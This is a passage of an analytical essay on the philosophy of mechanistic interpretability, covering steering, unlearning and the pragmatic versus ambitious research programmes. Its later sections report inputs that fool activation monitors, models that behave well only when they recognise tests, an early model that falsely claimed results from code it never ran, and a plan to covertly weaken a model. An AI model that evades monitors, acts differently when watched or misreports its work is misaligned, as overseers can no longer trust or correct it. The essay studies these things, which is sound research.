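Philosophers also disagree about whether a network has a single correct explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the search for one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide a concept into fewer or more features, and Williams and colleagues think we shouldn't assume that one division is correct. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

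Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that there is a unique underlying explanation for researchers to find. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. An edit that successfully changes the model's output mainly tests behavioural faithfulness.

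The two views differ on whether a network's own structure is enough to single out one explanation. In the three-unit network, it isn't enough if we judge explanations only by whether they match the activations, because "The third unit carries x" and "x − x + x, along three other axes" predict the same hidden values for every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that compress what they explain, an additional standard that would favour the shorter description. But Williams and colleagues could reply that the best compression depends on what we want to know.

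However, pluralism doesn't justify every explanation that leads to successful control. Although descriptions of a cell and of its molecules can both be true, it can't be true both that GPT-2's MLP block ordinarily supplies the order of the names and that the block supplies almost none of that information.

Williams and colleagues also distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. Researchers use "feature" for both, which makes the two easy to confuse. A steering experiment manipulates a candidate vehicle, whereas a claim about content is about what that vehicle represents.

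### Control handles and counterfactuals

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), the source of the phrase "control handle" quoted earlier, reaches a similar conclusion using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three kinds of causal question. Associational questions ask what goes together, interventional ones ask what happens if we change something, and counterfactual ones ask what would have happened in a particular case. Steering answers an interventional question. Saying that the model represents honesty means claiming that the vector corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation, and Joshi and colleagues argue that this claim needs further assumptions.

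Philosophers of causal explanation would also want evidence that the vector's effect transfers to other kinds of input and is confined to a small subspace. Ideally, they would also see that changes along the vector combine with other changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Shih and colleagues came close to this last test in their quaternion edits when they changed both the state and the next move.

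In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. The figure depends on how readers interpret words such as "encodes", and they attribute the mismatch to immature terminology rather than unreliable findings.

Joshi and colleagues are less convincing about necessity. Patching can show that changing a component is sufficient to change the output, but whether the component was necessary on a particular prompt is a counterfactual question, and they consider such questions largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. However, a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without the component, and compare the answers. The problem is serious in medicine, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment.

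Deciding what else to hold fixed remains difficult, as Joshi and colleagues also stress. When researchers disabled the strongest induction head, weaker heads took over. If the researchers had kept the weaker heads unchanged, the model would presumably have done worse. The strongest head was therefore unnecessary if the rest of the model is allowed to respond, but probably necessary if it isn't. Both answers are correct, so a researcher who calls a component necessary has to say what the experiment held fixed.

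### Many ways to produce one behaviour

Some sceptics think this flexibility limits what causal explanations of networks can achieve. Philosophers of mind call a mental state multiply realisable if different physical arrangements could produce it, and the sceptics argue that behaviours in neural networks are multiply realisable too. They cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who disabled layers of a language model and found that other layers typically made up for about 70% of the loss. They also cite Bailey and colleagues (2024), who searched for inputs that made a model produce harmful text while monitoring tools classified its activations as harmless. Even when defenders retrained a monitor after each attack, new attacks succeeded more than 70 times.

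The sceptical conclusion follows if an explanation has to cover every way a network could produce a behaviour. Quintana and colleagues' mice are a good test of that premise. They could detect patterns without normal V1 activity, but they relied on V1 again as soon as they could. It would be odd to deny that V1 explained how they ordinarily saw the patterns just because other circuits could replace it. Similarly, Bailey and colleagues found their inputs through a deliberate search, so the inputs show what can accompany harmful text, not what usually does.

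The natural-use claim can therefore hold despite multiple realisation, as long as researchers limit it to ordinary inputs. Multiple realisation is a bigger problem for the location claim, which is that the behaviour resides in this part and not others. Someone who relies on the location claim to monitor a model for harmful behaviour also has to consider the unusual routes, since an attacker will look for them.

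## Whether engineering needs a correct explanation

Someone who wants a model to be more polite may care only whether an intervention works, not how. For example, in *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers to correct two faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP misclassified objects that had a word written across them, and it tended to assign women lower-status jobs than men. The participants could see which sparse-autoencoder features contributed most to a classification, and could adjust each feature from zero to twice its original strength.

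All eight participants corrected both faults, although one never worked out that the written words were causing the first fault. But each fault had only two test cases, and participants warned that such corrections might not generalise and might cause errors elsewhere. Switching off a feature for "woman" might change "nurse" to "doctor" for one picture but introduce new errors on others.

### Judging an edit by its results

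An engineer can evaluate an edit without mentioning mechanisms at all:

- Effect: does the model now behave as intended, even when users word their requests differently?
- Side effects: what else has changed?
- Cost: how much computing, data and work does the edit take, and would a prompt do as well?
- Durability: does the effect survive further training and deliberate attempts to undo it?

At any given time, the value of an edit is roughly

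value = Σ p(x) [u_after(x) − u_before(x)] − cost

where p(x) is how often input x occurs in use and u(x) is how good the model's response to it is. Nothing in this formula refers to how the model works. A steering vector that nobody can interpret may score very well, while an edit based on a correct explanation is of little use if a prompt works better, as prompting did in AxBench. Physiological relevance, one of Craver's virtues for intervention tools, matters here only if it improves the results.

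In June 2026, Anthropic planned to make Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop frontier AI models, without telling the user, by methods that included steering vectors. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the plan from the models' system card, the developer's report on its tests of them. After a strong public reaction, Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours and switched to a visible fallback to an older model. The plan depended only on the influence claim, since the vectors could have made the model less effective without representing AI development.

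In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that safety work in general doesn't need mechanistic understanding. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule, and a model with terabytes of weights may have no accurate explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather set safety objectives, then directly measure and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons. The comparison with meteorology is a good argument against explaining every detail but a weaker one against seeking any explanation, because forecasters rely heavily on an account of how air, heat and moisture interact.

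### What tests leave out

The formula sums over every input, but engineers can test only some of them. Suppose they run n tests on randomly chosen inputs and see no failures. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the model could still fail as often as once in every thousand uses. This limit holds only if the test inputs resemble the real ones, and people who want to misuse a model will look for inputs unlike the ones tested.

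A correct account of the mechanism can suggest where to look for failures. For example, someone who knew where in a sentence ROME writes its new value might have predicted that edited models would mishandle negation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that compressing a model into a short explanation loses the edge cases, where the risks often are. They are probably right about any explanation meant to cover the whole model. But an explanation can point to a weakness without listing every case, as it does for negation.

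A plausible explanation can also mislead engineers about what needs testing. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering with vectors for positive emotions increased the model's destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions reduced them. Many people would have guessed the opposite from the labels. Engineers therefore have to test an edit whether or not they can explain it, and an explanation is useful in practice if it leads them to better edits or tests.

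### Editing the lookup instead of the answer

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) report one of the clearest cases in which an explanation seemed to help. Unlearning means training a model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. They suspected that many edits fail because they change the wrong stage of factual recall. In their account, which is much like that of Meng and colleagues, early MLP blocks look up facts about the subject and later components extract the answer in the required form. Editing the later stage might block one way of expressing a fact but leave the model able to express it in other ways.

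They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes who play one of three sports and facts from CounterFact. They compared several ways of choosing which weights to train:

1. Output-based localization. Causal tracing, or a faster approximation called attribution patching, picked the components with the largest effect on the answer.
2. Lookup localization. For the athletes, they chose the MLP blocks in the layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the sport rose sharply, roughly layers 2 to 8. For CounterFact, they first found the components that act directly on the answer, then the MLP blocks with the largest effect through those components.
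3. Baselines. They trained the whole model, all MLP blocks, or a random selection of components.

The training itself was ordinary fine-tuning, with one term for the facts to change, one for the facts to keep and one for general text. In one test, they trained the models to forget which athletes play basketball. The table gives the percentage of correct answers afterwards, so low scores are better in the first two columns:

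| Weights trained | Basketball players, original wording | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 |

Attribution patching looks perfect when tested with the wording used in training. When the same question came with a list of options, the model still picked basketball 77% of the time. An engineer who had tested only the original wording would have chosen a bad edit.

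Training only the lookup layers worked best on multiple choice, but training the whole model came fairly close. Every basketball player was in the set to be forgotten, so a model could score well just by avoiding the word "basketball".

A second test avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues picked 16 or 64 athletes at random and trained the models to name a wrong sport for each one. Every method did about equally well on the original wording, but only the edits to the lookup layers transferred usefully to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other methods by more than 40 points. These edits also did best on multiple choice on CounterFact, where other methods changed slightly more answers about similar subjects.

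They also tried to undo the edits by retraining the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers when causal tracing had chosen the weights to edit, and about 20% when the edits were to the lookup layers. But in an appendix they report that the baselines, including random components, were competitive with the lookup layers. The retraining result is therefore stronger evidence against causal tracing than for the lookup account. On CounterFact, retraining never recovered more than 7% of the answers, so that comparison is not very informative.

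### How much the explanation contributed

Hase and colleagues concluded that localization doesn't help editing, and Guo and colleagues offer their results as a correction. They agree that localization by causal tracing doesn't help, but argue that localization based on intermediate steps does. The multiple-choice results support this, because a method that targeted the wrong stage would probably have failed the multiple-choice test, as attribution patching did.

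It is less clear that the engineer needed the account of factual recall. In the sports tests, the lookup layers were a run of early MLP blocks, whereas the output-based methods mostly favoured later ones. No baseline trained early MLP blocks chosen without the mechanistic analysis. A rule of thumb such as "train the early MLP blocks" might have worked as well, and an engineer could have found it by trial and error using the multiple-choice test.

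Probes gave some further support. After edits placed by output-based methods, probes could still recover the athlete's original sport from early layers almost perfectly, whereas after edits to the lookup layers they mostly recovered the new sport. This difference is partly guaranteed, however, because an edit to a late layer can't change what earlier layers compute.

*LACUNA* (2026), however, reports that Lee and colleagues showed in 2025 that successful unlearning is not causally related to targeting the parameters that localization methods pick out. *LACUNA* also points out that researchers usually don't know which parameters hold a piece of knowledge. If they use one localization method to define the right answer and score another against it, they learn only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* therefore provides a testbed in which the location is known, much as Liu and Chen did for hidden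 pathways. The same problem affects Guo and colleagues' suggestion that unlearning success could be used to compare interpretability methods.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) gives more support to the view that mechanism matters. It holds the data and unlearning methods fixed and varies only the model. With all three methods tested, unlearning the chosen material did less damage to the rest of what a model had learned when its representations were more separate. Knowing how a model organises information might therefore help an engineer predict side effects, even if it doesn't identify the best place to edit.

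An explanation can also go out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a fixed localization during further training, because that training can change the circuits the localization described. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) sensibly treats evidence about where knowledge is stored as one input in deciding which weights to change, and allows for that decision to change later.

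### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much explanation to aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped focusing on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team would instead choose problems directly relevant to whether advanced AI goes well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests chosen because success on them should convince researchers that they are getting closer to their real goal.

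*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those have failed. It counts a method as successful only if it solves a task that matters and does so better than simpler methods. Nanda cites the team's own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders as an example of a mistake. The team measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, which revealed little about whether the autoencoders were useful. The team also predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

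In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI interpretability researcher Leo Gao defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao looks for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. If a circuit is sufficient, the behaviour should remain when researchers replace everything outside it with uninformative values, and if it is also necessary, the behaviour should disappear without it.

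Gao compares a fix that nobody understands to changing settings in broken software until it works again. A pragmatist could count such a fix as a success as long as it keeps passing good tests, but Gao considers it a kind of failure because nobody can tell when it will stop working. Gao also thinks understanding will matter most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when researchers need to know whether a model is scheming.

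The ambitious programme has made some progress by its own standard. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small handles sentences like the one about Mary and John, and they left out the MLP blocks. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, the individual numbers within a head. But the team did this in models it trained from scratch to have few connections. Gao says that on the strongest tests researchers can devise, every existing technique scores "precisely zero".

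One reply to Gao's post argues that full understanding is impossible because models absorb more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. It adds that if the goal is only to get more reliable answers about a model, it is hard to see how this differs from the pragmatic programme. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, by contrast, criticises pragmatism. It argues that if interpretability methods have to beat baselines that ignore the model's internals, the methods that do well on the metric will survive whether or not they produce understanding.

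Researchers can also use an explanation long after they find it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* says that the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to transformers, and that causal abstraction improved steering. A short-term proxy task might have missed these benefits, though an idea can inspire a better design without being a correct explanation.

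The two programmes would lead to similar tests for most edits. The programmes differ when no test can measure what the engineer wants to know, as in the example Nanda uses to introduce the pragmatic approach.

### Steering a model to stop it noticing tests

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda presents this as a practical success because interpretability researchers had fixed a test that no longer worked.

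But nobody can check the 8% the way Guo and colleagues could check whether a model had forgotten a sport. Anthropic wanted to know what the model would do if it believed the situation was real, and used the steered model as a stand-in. How well this works depends on what the vector represents and how the model uses it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the same kind of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the result. Inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness led to modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. It had limited effects on other evaluations. The inference goes like this:

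1. The unedited model represents the fact that it may be in a test.
2. Steering weakens that representation.
3. The steered model cooperates with misuse somewhat more often.
4. So the model may also do so in real use, when it doesn't think it is being tested.

The influence claim is enough for step 3. Step 4 also needs the content claim, because the vector has to represent being tested and not something else that affects cooperation. It needs the natural-use claim too, because the unedited model's responses must depend on this representation.

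Anthropic itself gives a reason to doubt the content claim. Noticing a test might be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. Steering would then have removed a defence that the model has in real use, and the unsteered tests would be more accurate than step 4 suggests. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be hard to settle. One way would be to check whether the same representation is active when the model faces real attempts at misuse. If it is, the unsteered tests are probably the better guide to real use.

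Alternatively, adding any sufficiently long vector may make the model less careful. Random vectors of the same length are the natural control, and are worth including because a vector for the wrong task worked as well as the right one in one test by Shih and colleagues. The limited effects on other evaluations are some evidence against general damage, but cooperation with misuse may be easier to disturb than other behaviour. Even if random vectors had no effect, the steering vector could still represent suspicion of misuse, so this control mainly supports the claim that the direction matters.

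Researchers should also check whether steering weakened the awareness it was meant to weaken. According to Mowshowitz, steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 said it was in a test but had little effect on its unspoken awareness, so much of the awareness may have remained. The inference that some hidden risk exists doesn't depend on the location claim, since weakening one of several representations could reveal the risk. But if other parts of the model still represented the test, the modest increase may understate how differently the model would behave without any awareness of being tested.

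Anthropic later repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 and found that inhibiting evaluation awareness increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Such comparisons help track changes between models, but the same procedure for making steering vectors may capture somewhat different things in different models.

The section on model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on reading activations instead of steering. It uses natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and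 colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

In one example from the card, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that a game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way of running code. The description of its activations included the words "never actually ran it", and Anthropic could confirm that no run had taken place. That supports the content claim, but a description alone can't show that the information influenced what the model wrote.

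The same gap affects the newest figures on evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a judge model found signs that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Steering the model on those same transcripts, with random vectors for comparison, would help to answer that question, but the answer would still depend on whether the vector represents being tested.
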